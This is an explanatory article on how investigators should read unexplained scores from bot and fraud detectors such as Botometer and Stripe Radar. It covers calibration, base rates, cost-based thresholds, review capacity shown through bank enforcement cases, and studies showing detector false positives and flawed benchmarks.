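# How investigators use unexplained AI scores in bot and fraud detection

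## What a score tells an investigator and what it leaves out

Bot and fraud detection uses software to pick out automated accounts and dishonest transactions from more cases than people could read. The software usually relies on a classifier, a program that gives each case a number called a *score*. A higher score means the case is more likely to be a fraud or a bot (an account run wholly or partly by a program). An operator sets a *threshold*, and the software *flags* any case that scores above it and treats that case differently, for example by blocking it or sending it to a person. The person who opens a flagged case often sees a *bare score*, a number or label without the reasons behind it.

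*Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022) discusses a Twitter account that scores 4.8 out of 5 on Botometer, a public bot detector built at Indiana University. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a manual for merchants who use the payment company's fraud tool Radar, shows a payment in a merchant's review queue with a score of 68 on a scale from 0 to 99. The reason field in the payment record contains "elevated_risk_level", which restates the score in words.

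An investigator who sees a score of 68 knows roughly that the case resembles past bots or past frauds more than most cases do. She doesn't know which feature of the account or payment produced the resemblance, so she has nothing in particular to check. If she knew, for example, that the delivery address was a continent away from the cardholder's home, she could call the cardholder and ask about it.

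### From labelled cases to a number

Most of these classifiers are supervised, meaning that engineers train them on past cases already labeled as bot or human, or as fraudulent or legitimate payments. The engineers describe each case as a list of numbers, called features. A learning algorithm searches for rules that separate the two groups, and the classifier applies those rules to new cases.

Botometer is a good example of how a score is produced because its makers published the steps. For each account, it fetches the 200 most recent tweets, along with tweets that mention the account, and computes over 1,000 features. These cover the account's profile, friends and network, and the timing, language and sentiment of its posts. Some are simple, such as the length of the screen name or the number of adjectives. The features go into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that each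 apply a series of tests and vote "bot" or "human". In the early versions, the score was the fraction of trees that voted "bot".

Yang, Varol and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social Bots* that version 4 of Botometer has a separate random forest for each kind of bot in the training data and one more for humans. Botometer takes the most decisive forest's output and rescales it into a final score between 0 and 1. Users also get the sub-scores, so they can see, for example, that an account looks more like a purchased fake follower than a spammer. The sub-scores partly explain the final score, but they don't identify the posts or habits responsible for it.

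The labels a model learns from affect its scores as much as the algorithm does. Version 4 learned from about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans in 14 datasets. Some labels came from human annotators, some from lists of celebrities, and some from fake followers that the researchers had bought. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective, agreed definition of a social bot, and that even experienced researchers struggle to classify ambiguous accounts. So the *ground truth*, the independently established answer against which people test a score, is partly a matter of judgement. Labels for payment fraud are somewhat more reliable because a cardholder can say whether she made the purchase, although cardholders sometimes lie.

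Botometer no longer scores live accounts. According to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026), the tool's regular operation ended in mid-2023 as Twitter tightened access to its data, and the version that returned in September 2024 provides only past scores.

### A bare score from a commercial interface

Commercial tools follow the same recipe with less on display. The company Fingerprint sells a product that trains a separate model for each type of fraud on the customer's own past cases, as reported in Help Net Security's *Fingerprint trains specialized models to detect distinct fraud types*. The product page, Fingerprint's *Fraud Score*, asks for customers who can label at least 1,000 instances of fraud, and it prints a sample of what they get back:

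| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| label | bad_guest | chargebacks |
| category | account_takeover | payment_fraud |
| prediction | true | false |
| ml_score | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| threshold | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| version | 3 | 5 |

An analyst who opens the first entry learns that version 3 of the account-takeover model gave the case a score of 0.78, and that the threshold was 0.65. From these numbers, the analyst can see that the score exceeded the threshold by a fair margin. The version number is useful because scores from different versions of a model may not be comparable. But the entry contains nothing about the device, the login or the customer's history.

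Fingerprint also sells an older-style "Suspect Score" that is easier to explain because it uses a published list of weights, one for each warning sign. For instance, running the app on a simulated iPhone has a weight of 16. Customers can change the weights. An analyst can often work out from the total which signs produced it.

### Score, probability, confidence and evidence

People run these four together constantly, and the interfaces do little to stop them.

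If a random forest returns a score of 0.7, 70% of its trees voted "bot". Users misread this as meaning that 70% of such accounts are bots. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) report in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that the mistake was common among early users and persisted after the team put an explanation on the website. The team eventually changed the display to a scale from 0 to 5, largely so that the number would stop looking like a percentage.

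Investigators can read a score as a probability only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 should turn out positive. Botometer's developers used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the classifier's past outputs and adjusts the scores to match the observed frequencies without changing the order of the accounts.

Even then the probability holds only for a population like the one used for the calibration, and this is where the *base rate* comes in, the share of all cases that really are bots or fraud. Yang and colleagues describe their training data as roughly half bots (the datasets they list actually hold 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans). Their estimate for Twitter as a whole was 9–15%. Bayes' rule makes the correction:

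P(bot | S) = P(bot) × P(S | bot) / P(S)

The probability that an account with a given score is a bot depends on the base rate, which is the share of accounts in the population that are bots. Suppose an account has a score of 0.8, calibrated on a population that is half bots. In that population, the account has an 80% chance of being a bot, so a bot is four times as likely as a human to get that score. If only 15% of accounts are bots, the odds before looking at the score are 15 to 85. Multiplying by four gives 60 to 85, or a probability of about 41%.

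Botometer reports the corrected figure separately, as the Complete Automation Probability, which assumes a base rate of 15%. For the account that scored 4.8 out of 5, it is 90%. This probability is much more informative than the score, but an investigator should still ask whether 15% suits her case. If a journalist checks accounts because they already look suspicious, a larger share of them will be bots, and Yang and colleagues agree that the assumed base rate should then be higher. The critique *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) adds that moving the threshold amounts to changing the assumed base rate, so a researcher who picks a threshold is assuming something about how common bots are, perhaps without noticing.

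Fraud vendors' scores mean different things. MaxMind's *Overall risk score* defines the company's score as a probability, so 20 means a 20% chance of fraud. Stripe's manual ties its scores to risk levels instead. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* describes a reversed scale for the bot detector reCAPTCHA, where 1.0 means the visitor is very likely legitimate.

Base rates also explain why a system that sounds accurate can produce many wrong flags. In Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments and says that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. That 0.1% is a *false positive rate*, the share of genuine cases that the system wrongly flags. In a million payments, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and Radar would block about 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, which would be perfect *recall*, only about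 half of the blocked payments would be fraudulent. That share is the *precision*, and it is what a reviewer most needs to know about a flagged case. Specialists also confuse these measures. *Botometer 101* gives 10% as the "false positive rate" for accounts above 4.8, but the figure is the share of flagged accounts that are human, which is one minus the precision.

Confidence is a separate measure of how much data the system has to work with. Botometer performs poorly on inactive accounts because they provide too little data. A score near 0.5 might come from such an account or from a busy one that mixes scripted and hand-written posts, and an investigator can't tell which from the score alone. reCAPTCHA has a special code for scores based on too little traffic. The word "confidence" can also be misleading in other systems. The sample reply in MaxMind's *minFraud API Responses* includes a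 device "confidence" of 99, which means that the device identifier almost certainly belongs to one device and doesn't indicate whether the payment is fraudulent.

Evidence is a fact about the case that somebody can verify. For example, one of the reasons MaxMind gives for a score is that the customer's internet address belongs to an anonymous network. An analyst can look that up, and can also consider that many honest people use such networks. Lists of reasons are often *post-hoc explanations*, which the software computes after scoring to show which inputs raised or lowered the score. They help an analyst decide where to look, but the model has already counted those inputs, so an analyst who treats the list as additional support for the score counts them twice. A *corroborating check* is evidence that someone gathers independently of the score, such as by calling the cardholder. *Over-reliance*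 means following a wrong score when available evidence would have shown the error. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

### Why the reasons are missing

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks*, which uses card-fraud detection as one of its examples, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, readers' lack of technical training, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself.

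One reason a score may go unexplained is the complexity of the model. In mid-2022 Stripe moved Radar entirely to a deep neural network, a model with many layers of learned weights. A Stripe engineer acknowledges that such networks are harder to explain than simpler models and calls this a trade-off the team accepted. The engineer also mentions an internal table of the features that most raised or lowered a payment's score. Staff used it to answer support cases, but customers couldn't see it at the time. Stripe could therefore explain a score at least partly, even with a neural network. Complexity is also partly a choice. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on public-sector machine learning in five countries. Staff at two tax agencies said they could build neural networks but often used simpler models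 because colleagues trusted what they could follow.

Trade secrecy is the second cause. Cofone and Strandburg argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that regulators shouldn't accept secrecy claims at face value, because these claims can also hide bias or poor work. Veale's interviewees did not raise trade secrets, probably because many of their agencies had built or owned their systems. The problem is probably worse for scores that an organisation buys.

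Agencies may also keep a model's details secret to avoid tipping off offenders. A tax official told Veale that the agency's model might lose its usefulness if the weights became public, which is a sensible worry about fraudsters. Another agency went further and kept the individual risk indicators from its own auditors, because its analytics lead feared they would investigate according to their idea of the model instead of its actual output. Veale notes that most such worries about gaming were precautionary and not based on experience.

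The fourth cause, which seems to be common, is that the reasons exist but the interface leaves them out. Stripe shows them on a separate page, but its *Risk insights* says the company stores this data for only up to six months, so an investigator who reopens an old case may find only the score. MaxMind sends the score to customers on every plan but includes the reasons in the automated reply on only one. Customers on the other plans can look them up by hand in the web portal, according to MaxMind's *How to enhance your fraud strategy with minFraud risk score reasons*. Google releases reCAPTCHA's reason codes once the customer has added a billing account.

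A reviewer can't tell from her screen whether nobody can explain a score or someone has withheld the reasons for it. If nobody can explain it, she has to rely on an approximate post-hoc explanation and her own corroborating checks. If someone has withheld the reasons, she can ask for them or escalate the case, which means passing it to a senior investigator for deeper checks. An argument for hiding reasons from suspects does not by itself justify hiding them from the people who judge the suspects. Cofone and Strandburg make this point more generally when they propose different disclosures for different audiences.

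### Who receives the scores

Software processes most scores without anyone looking at them. Elmas found 250 million queries in Botometer's logs for September 2020 to June 2023, 97.5% of them from bulk users. The people who do look at scores worry about different errors. In a 2018 survey of 731 visitors to Botometer's website, occasional users worried more about humans misclassified as bots, while frequent users worried more about missed bots.

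Payment analysts review the middling scores, called the *review band*, that aren't decided automatically, and a mistake either turns away a paying customer or leaves the merchant with the cost of a fraud. Platform teams decide whether accounts stay up, so a mistake either silences a real person or leaves a manipulation campaign running. Researchers and journalists use scores to support public claims, and a wrong score can distort a finding about an election or label a named person a bot. Benefit investigators decide whether to open a case against a claimant, where a false flag can cost a household the money it lives on and a missed fraud costs the public money.

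## How thresholds turn a score into approval, review or blocking

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online merchant uses two thresholds to decide what happens to each payment. The researchers withheld the merchant's name so that they could publish the details.

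The merchant's classifier is a random forest that gives each card payment a score from 0 to 1,000. Software approves payments that score below 500 (82.1% of all payments) and rejects those that score 617 or more (3.2%). Fraud analysts review the payments in between. Fixed rules also send 6.2% of payments to analysts whatever their score. Analysts therefore review roughly 15% to 21% of payments, depending on whether the published approval and rejection shares already exclude the rule-based cases.

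The analyst's screen shows the billing and delivery addresses, the items, the location of the customer's internet address, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. She can approve the payment, reject it or escalate it to a senior analyst, who does more research or asks the customer whether they are really trying to buy something. The researchers counted escalation as ten extra minutes and assumed that the senior analyst always decides correctly.

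Apart from the rule-based cases, then, analysts see only the payments on which the model is least decisive. About 15% of the reviewed payments were fraudulent, so the score alone leaves a lot of doubt about any one of them. This also means that a model's accuracy across all payments is a poor guide to its accuracy in the review band. The overall figure includes a great many easy cases that no analyst ever opens. (How well analysts do inside the band is a matter for the experiments described later.)

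A merchant gets much better feedback about a lower threshold that is too high than about an upper threshold that is too low. If a fraudulent payment scores 490 and the software approves it, the merchant finds out when the cardholder disputes the charge. If an honest customer's payment scores 620 and the software blocks it, the merchant may never find out about the mistake, because the merchant can't tell from a blocked payment whether it would have been fraudulent.

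### Weighing the two mistakes

Leave the analysts out for a moment and suppose that the merchant can only approve or block. Let p be the calibrated probability that a payment is fraudulent, C_FP the cost of a false positive (blocking a genuine payment) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (letting a fraud through). Correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_FP

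expected cost of approving = p × C_FN

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranging gives the rule:

block when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the same formula and credits it to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If missed fraud and wrongful blocking do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. It falls as the harm from missed fraud grows and rises as the harm from wrongful blocking grows.

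Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated what the merchant loses by blocking a genuine payment and by missing a fraud, partly by asking its analysts. They used the estimates to grade the analysts' decisions, but the same estimates also give a threshold. For a blocked genuine payment, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale, because the customer may try another card, and a 10% chance of losing the customer for good. They valued the customer's future purchases at three times the present one, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the purchase. They put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the value of the purchase, to cover the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge, and the risk that lax checks attract more fraud and bring penalties.

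For a $100 purchase, a wrongful block therefore costs $80 and a missed fraud costs $300. The merchant should block when the probability of fraud is above 80 / (80 + 300), or about 21%. At 30%, approving the payment has an expected cost of $90 and blocking it $56, so the merchant should block. At 15%, approving costs $45 and blocking $68, so it should approve. Cases in the merchant's review band average about 15%, so if no analysts were available to review them, approving the whole band would cost less than blocking it, assuming the frauds are no larger than the other purchases.

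The formula gives an exact threshold, but the costs entered into it are uncertain estimates. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried a range of other plausible costs to see whether their conclusions held up. The most extreme combinations give thresholds of about 5% and 62%. So the same merchant, using the same model, could justify blocking at almost any score in the lower half of the scale, depending on how well it thinks its customers tolerate being wrongly blocked.

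Other organisations consider false positives the worse mistake. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of methods for turning scores into probabilities, gives an example in which a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative. The threshold is then 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. A platform that would much rather leave a bot up than silence a real person might choose a similar threshold.

### What goes wrong when the score isn't a probability

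The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A score that only ranks cases correctly isn't enough, as *To do or not to do* (2021) points out in its discussion of cost-sensitive thresholds.

Reading the merchant's scores as percentages could be expensive. Only about 15% of the payments that analysts reviewed were fraudulent, even though most of them presumably scored between 500 and 617 out of 1,000. A new manager might reasonably take a score of 500 to mean a 50% chance of fraud, work out the 21% threshold correctly, and tell the software to block everything above 210. The software would then block the entire review band. For every 100 purchases of $100 in the band, blocking the 85 genuine ones would cost 85 × $80 = $6,800, while approving all 100 would cost 15 × $300 = $4,500. The software would also block all the payments between 210 and 500, where fraud is presumably rarer still.

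One remedy is to recalibrate the scores, as Botometer's developers did. Another is to choose a cut-off without using probabilities. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes a method called thresholding, which tries every possible cut-off on past cases with known answers, adds up the cost of the mistakes at each one, and keeps the cut-off with the lowest total. This works even if a score of 500 means a 15% probability. As with calibration, though, the result holds only for a population like the one the past cases came from.

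### The same tool in two populations

Suppose a platform runs a bot detector on 100,000 accounts. The threshold gives a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which sounds like a good tool. As with Stripe's blocked payments, the precision depends on the base rate:

| | 2% are bots | 20% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots in the population | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Bots flagged (90%) | 1,800 | 18,000 |
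| Humans flagged (5%) | 4,900 | 4,000 |
| Total flags | 6,700 | 22,000 |
| Precision | about 27% | about 82% |

When bots make up 2% of a collection, there are 49 humans for every bot, and nearly three out of four flags are wrong. If the developers had tested the tool on a collection that was half bots, they would have measured about 95% precision, and a reviewer who remembered that figure would trust the flags far too much.

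Raising the threshold flags fewer humans but misses more bots. If a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to 1% and the recall to 70%, the tool would flag 1,400 bots and 980 humans in the population with 2% bots, for a precision of about 59%. It would miss 600 bots instead of 200.

Payment fraud can be much rarer than 2%. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of Pix, the instant-payment system run by Brazil's central bank. In the central bank's data, customers dispute 0.030% of transfers as fraudulent, and banks accept the claim for 0.0056% of transfers, or about one in 18,000. The true rate must be higher, since some victims never report. In a million Pix transfers, a detector with the error rates in the table would catch about 50 frauds and wrongly flag about 50,000 honest transfers, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. Pix handles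 5.94 billion transfers a month, which would produce around 300 million wrong flags, more than any bank has the staff to review.

### Actions between approving and blocking

A flag that is right 27% of the time is a poor reason to delete an account but can be a good reason to ask for more evidence. Suppose the platform asks all 6,700 flagged accounts in the first column to pass an extra verification step, such as confirming a phone number, and that 90% of the bots and 5% of the humans fail it, the same rates at which the detector flags them. Then 1,620 bots and 245 humans fail, so about 87% of the accounts that fail both tests are bots.

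This only works if the corroborating check's mistakes are independent of the detector's. If the check uses the same information as the score, it will tend to be wrong about the same people, and the improvement could be small. The same applies when the check is an analyst making a phone call.

The cost rule also explains why milder actions start at lower scores. If a check on the $100 purchase costs $6 of somebody's time and always gives the right answer, it is cheaper than approving when p × $300 is more than $6, or p is above 2%. It is cheaper than blocking when (1 − p) × $80 is more than $6, or p is below 92.5%. The review band lies between those two thresholds. For a $20 purchase, a wrong approval costs $60 and a wrong block costs $16, so with a $6 check the band narrows to 10–62.5%. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows it further. Still, a merchant that followed this arithmetic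 would use different thresholds for different purchases, and would check a lot of expensive ones.

Delay is another intermediate action, and it matters most when nobody can reverse a payment. A Pix transfer settles in seconds and is final. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from the central bank's training material in which the owners of the first accounts to receive stolen money passed it on within two to four minutes. In 2025, the official recovery procedure returned only 9% of the money in accepted claims. Brazilian rules therefore let the paying bank hold a suspicious transfer for review for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. In the simulator, a held transfer goes through if nobody reviews it in time.

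Platforms and payment companies can also limit what a suspicious account can do. A social network might leave a suspected bot's posts up but stop recommending them. If the suspicion is wrong, a real person loses some audience but keeps the account. These mistakes are hard to count because the person may never notice, and so never complain.

Limits are weak when people can easily open another account. Cash App, a payment service owned by Block, let customers who hadn't fully proved their identity move up to $1,000 in 30 days per linked card or bank account. This limit depended on identity checks, not on a score. According to the *Consent Order* (2025) between Block and New York's financial regulator, the NYDFS, the company filed one suspicious activity report covering 91 people with 16,811 accounts.

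### When the number of reviewers sets the threshold

Besides the costs of mistakes, the threshold in practice often depends on how many cases people can review. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives limited human capacity as the reason organisations commonly use a model to select alerts for experts.

If a detector flags 6,700 accounts but reviewers can handle 2,000, the operator can raise the threshold until only 2,000 accounts exceed it, or leave 4,700 flags unread. Raising the threshold stops the detector from flagging accounts just below the new line, although they are no less suspicious than before.

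Bank of America is the best-documented recent example. In October 2026, the bank admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) to wilful violations of US anti-money-laundering law between 2018 and 2025. (FinCEN is the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, and "wilful" here includes reckless disregard.) The penalty was $1.2 billion. The case concerns money laundering rather than fraud, and the bank's system added up points under fixed rules rather than using machine learning. But investigators saw much the same thing as they would with a machine-learned fraud score, a total that either reached the threshold or didn't.

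Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) describes how the bank's system gave points to individual alerts, grouped them by customer, and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank had originally chosen this threshold by judgement, and kept it until December 2023. When the bank tested groups that scored just under 20, between 38% and 45% of them led to a suspicious activity report, which a US bank must file when it suspects that a transaction involves crime.

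That is a remarkably high yield for cases that the system was leaving alone. By the logic of the cost rule, an organisation that declines to investigate cases with a 40% yield is acting as if a missed report costs at most two and a half times as much as an investigation. It's hard to believe that anyone at the bank would have defended that ratio out loud. (A report is not proof of a crime, so the yield doesn't tell us how many of these customers were laundering money.)

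Staffing looks like a much better explanation. When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it expected the number of investigations to double and estimated it would need about 750 more people. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* puts the increase at about 16,000 investigations a month, or roughly one per new employee per working day. In 2021, the bank had readjusted its points with the stated aim of "case load reduction" and had treated some loss of reports as "permissible". FinCEN found that the old settings had probably saved the bank hundreds of millions of dollars. After lowering the threshold, the bank searched its past records and found nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion.

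Review was also a bottleneck. *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) cites a finding by a second regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), that 200,000 of the bank's alerts had no assigned investigator in 2024. Lowering the threshold without adding staff may therefore just leave more flagged cases unread.

Block's backlog of alerts at Cash App grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, partly because the company failed to foresee how many alerts its new customers would generate and partly because its new monitoring tools raised more of them. The New York regulator found that in 2021 and 2022 investigations began an average of 70 days after an alert. Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to finish reviewing an alert and recommend whether to report it. The company paid $40 million to settle this and other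 failings.

The same order shows that an organisation isn't always free to weigh the costs for itself. Block scored Bitcoin transfers by the share of the recipient's money that was connected to terrorism. Like the online merchant, it used two thresholds, raising an alert only when the figure passed 1% and automatically blocking the transfer only when it passed 10%. The regulator objected that sending any amount to such recipients is illegal, and that Block had no risk analysis to justify a threshold above zero.

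Another response to a long queue is to let software close some of the alerts, which adds a second threshold that reviewers may not know exists. National Law Review's *The OCC’s Recent Consent Order Is a Warning for Community Banks* reports that, in an order published in May 2026, the OCC found that a savings bank's triage system had automatically closed a very high percentage of its alerts, including ones that people should have examined. According to Crowley and Priamursky, once an analyst at Bank of America had cleared an alert as a false positive, the bank's system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria. One analyst's mistake could therefore let similar payments through without review.

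Better scheduling can recover some capacity without a change to the threshold. In the Pix simulations, 52% of the alerts under one fixed rule expired before anyone reviewed them. When Zeimarani and colleagues kept total working hours the same but matched analysts' shifts to the times when alerts arrived, only 2% expired. With a full team, a fixed rule did better than one that took queue length into account, but that advantage disappeared with half the team. The simulations use several assumed inputs, so the exact figures may not apply to a real bank, but they suggest that a threshold chosen for a full team should be reconsidered when half the team is away.

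## How the accuracy of bot and fraud scores is measured

An operator has to compare a detector's scores with ground-truth labels for a set of cases to find out how often its flags are right and how many bots or frauds it misses. These labels are usually harder to get than scores, and many disputes about a detector's accuracy turn out to be about the labels.

### Where the right answers come from

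Most bot labels come from people who looked at an account and judged whether it was a bot. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined 28 datasets of Twitter accounts and found that researchers or hired crowdworkers had labelled most of them by hand. Annotators tend to agree with each other, but they can still be wrong. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Some teams also discard accounts their annotators can't agree on. That removes the hardest cases, so a detector will perform better on the test than in real use.

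Other researchers collect accounts already known to be bots or people. The website Botwiki lists accounts that are openly identified as bots, such as those that post computer-generated art. These labels are reliable, but the bots may behave quite differently from ones designed to pass as people. Suspended accounts are a convenient but worse source, because platforms suspend people as well as programs, keep their removal systems secret, and miss some bots.

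Labels can also change meaning as datasets pass from one team to another. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, the largest group of "bots" in Botometer's 2019 training data was a sample of spammy and promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected the accounts had called them "content polluters" and had not claimed they were automated.

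For payment fraud, the usual label is a chargeback, which happens when a cardholder disputes a payment and their bank takes the money back from the merchant. But some disputes are about billing errors or goods that never arrived, and some victims never notice the fraud. Confirming fraud through an investigation is more careful, but investigators mostly open cases in response to a score or a tip, so the frauds they confirm resemble the kinds the system is already designed to detect. A confession usually settles an individual case, but only people who are confronted confess, and some may confess falsely just to end the matter.

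### Botometer on accounts with known answers

The best-known independent test of a bot detector is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows clearly how to run such a test. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, chose accounts that a person would find easy to classify: 516 German and 502 US politicians, 928 self-declared bots (mostly from Botwiki), 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's own developers had labelled. They used version 3 of Botometer to score all 4,134 accounts every day from March to early June 2019.

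One summary measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Botometer's developers had reported 0.94, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser measured 0.85. Their AUC was 0.93 for telling US politicians from the self-declared bots, but only 0.77 for telling German politicians from the same bots.

Unlike AUC, precision depends on how common bots are, so a tool with a respectable AUC of 0.85 can still have low precision. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots. They applied two thresholds from published studies, 0.76 on Botometer's 0-to-1 scale and 0.25 on the Complete Automation Probability, the version of the score that corrects for the base rate.

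| Accounts | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five datasets | Score of 0.76 | 59% | 20% |
| German politicians and self-declared bots | Score of 0.76 | 24% | 10% |
| All five datasets | Probability of 0.25 | 55% | 29% |
| German politicians and self-declared bots | Probability of 0.25 | 30% | 18% |

At the stricter-sounding threshold of 0.76, only 59% of flagged accounts were bots, and Botometer still missed four bots in five. The false positive rate was only about 2.5%, which most people would consider low. The estimate that 15% of all accounts are bots is also less reliable than it looks, because it came from an earlier version of Botometer and nobody had checked those results by hand.

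The scores also changed over time. During the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. So did 14% of the bots in the developers' dataset, 7% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians. Two researchers who collected scores a month apart could therefore publish noticeably different lists of bots.

Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser looked at all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one who might qualify, because her Facebook posts also went out on Twitter automatically. Most of the others had not been tweeting.

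Language probably accounts for some of the gap between the US and German results, but Botometer's training data may also have contributed. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil report that Botometer misclassified 47% of members of the US Congress as bots in April 2018, at the usual threshold of 0.5, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data in the meantime. If so, Botometer had been trained on the correct labels for the US half of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test, which took place in spring 2019. Botometer made far more errors on other known humans in May 2019, misclassifying 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa.

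### Re-checking accounts that studies had counted as bots

Testing a detector on the accounts of politicians and laureates can show that it makes mistakes, but those accounts aren't much like the ones researchers study. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore also examined accounts that Botometer had flagged in two real research settings.

A published study reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were social bots. The original data wasn't available, so Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the procedure in May 2019 with the same threshold of 0.76, and it flagged 51.8% of the followers, or 270,572 accounts, as bots. The followers can hardly have changed that much in 20 months. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th one, and read the tweets and interactions of these 109 accounts. They judged that none was a bot. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted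 only once, and a new account with a single tweet reliably got a score near the maximum.

The other was a study of vaccine tweets, for which the researchers shared their list of 197,971 "bots". Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account, 132 in all, of which 11 no longer existed. Among the remaining 121, they found 116 humans with no sign of automation, including a pediatrician in California and a former director at the World Health Organization. The other five accounts used some automation, for instance to post job openings, but none was spreading vaccine misinformation. Counting those five as bots, the precision is about 4%.

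These results are terrible for Botometer, and I don't see a way to defend the two bot counts, but the numbers are a little less decisive than Gallwitz and Kreil suggest. They conclude that the best estimate of social bots among the party followers is zero, but a sample of 109 with no bots is compatible with a bot share of up to about 3%, or around 8,000 of the flagged accounts. In the vaccine sample, the 11 deleted accounts may well have included more bots than the rest. If all 11 were bots, the precision would rise to 12%. The reviewers were also already critics of Botometer and knew it had flagged every account they looked at. Since they checked only flagged accounts, they could measure precision but not recall.

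Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams that did check their own data, with similar results. One labelled a random sample of 500 accounts from the debate about masks and found no bots, while Botometer flagged 29 of the accounts. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and found that one was automated.

### Why good benchmark results don't carry over

A tool with an AUC of 0.94 can do this badly partly because of the base rate, as in the calculation for two populations in the previous section. Hays and colleagues found another reason in the datasets.

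Researchers tested very small decision trees in place of sophisticated models on popular benchmarks, the shared datasets used to compare detectors. Each tree used between one and four yes/no questions about an account. On most benchmarks, the trees were nearly as accurate as the best published detector. On *cresci-2017*, one of the most widely used, a single question was enough for 98% accuracy.

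That question was whether the account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts in the dataset came from an earlier project on detecting natural disasters, in which a program replied to people who tweeted about earthquakes. A detector that learned this rule would classify almost every account in the benchmark correctly but be useless anywhere else. In another benchmark, *twibot-2020*, the best single question was whether Twitter had verified the account. The dataset's makers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human, so the detector was partly reproducing their labelling rule.

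Hays and colleagues then trained models on all the benchmarks but one and tested them on the one they had left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots correctly flagged and the share of humans correctly passed. Guessing would score 50%. When they left out *twibot-2020*, the model scored 78% on the datasets it had trained on and 55% on *twibot-2020*. Results for most of the other benchmarks were also close to guessing. The main exceptions, at 77% to 84%, were datasets that shared accounts with the training data or whose collectors had used similar methods.

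Hays and colleagues trained fairly simple models on one dataset and tested them on another. The results were similar whether the models used only four counts, such as followers and tweets, or every feature that the two datasets shared. Botometer is more complex, with over 1,000 features, but more features also increase the chance that a model picks up accidental patterns like "earthquake".

A natural remedy is to add more datasets, with a separate model for each kind of bot, as Botometer's version 4 does. Hays and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In a test using only spam bots, a small decision tree correctly identified which of seven datasets an account came from 97% of the time. Each dataset therefore seems to cover only a small part of the spam-bot population, and new spam bots may fall outside all of them.

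An investigator can therefore learn little from a benchmark figure about how accurate the scores are for the accounts she is reviewing. Checking a sample of a few hundred of her own cases by hand would be much more informative.

### Stable scores and calibrated scores

Developers sometimes report that a detector's scores are stable. In *On the Stability of BotHunter Scores*, Ng, Robertson and Carley (2021) collected tweets from 5,000 Twitter accounts over 150 days and scored them with BotHunter, a detector from Carnegie Mellon University. The scores changed little on average, usually too little to move an account across the threshold for labeling it a bot. They recommend a threshold of 0.70 and at least 20 to 50 tweets per account, because scores based on fewer tweets varied more.

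The advice about tweets is useful, and it fits what happened to Botometer's one-tweet users. But stable scores can still be inaccurate. A program that always gave every account a score of 0.9 would be perfectly stable. At the recommended threshold, BotHunter initially classified almost half of the 5,000 accounts as bots, far more than the 9–15% that Botometer's developers estimated for Twitter. Because the study had no ground truth for these accounts, we can't tell whether the sample was unusual or the detector mistook many people for bots.

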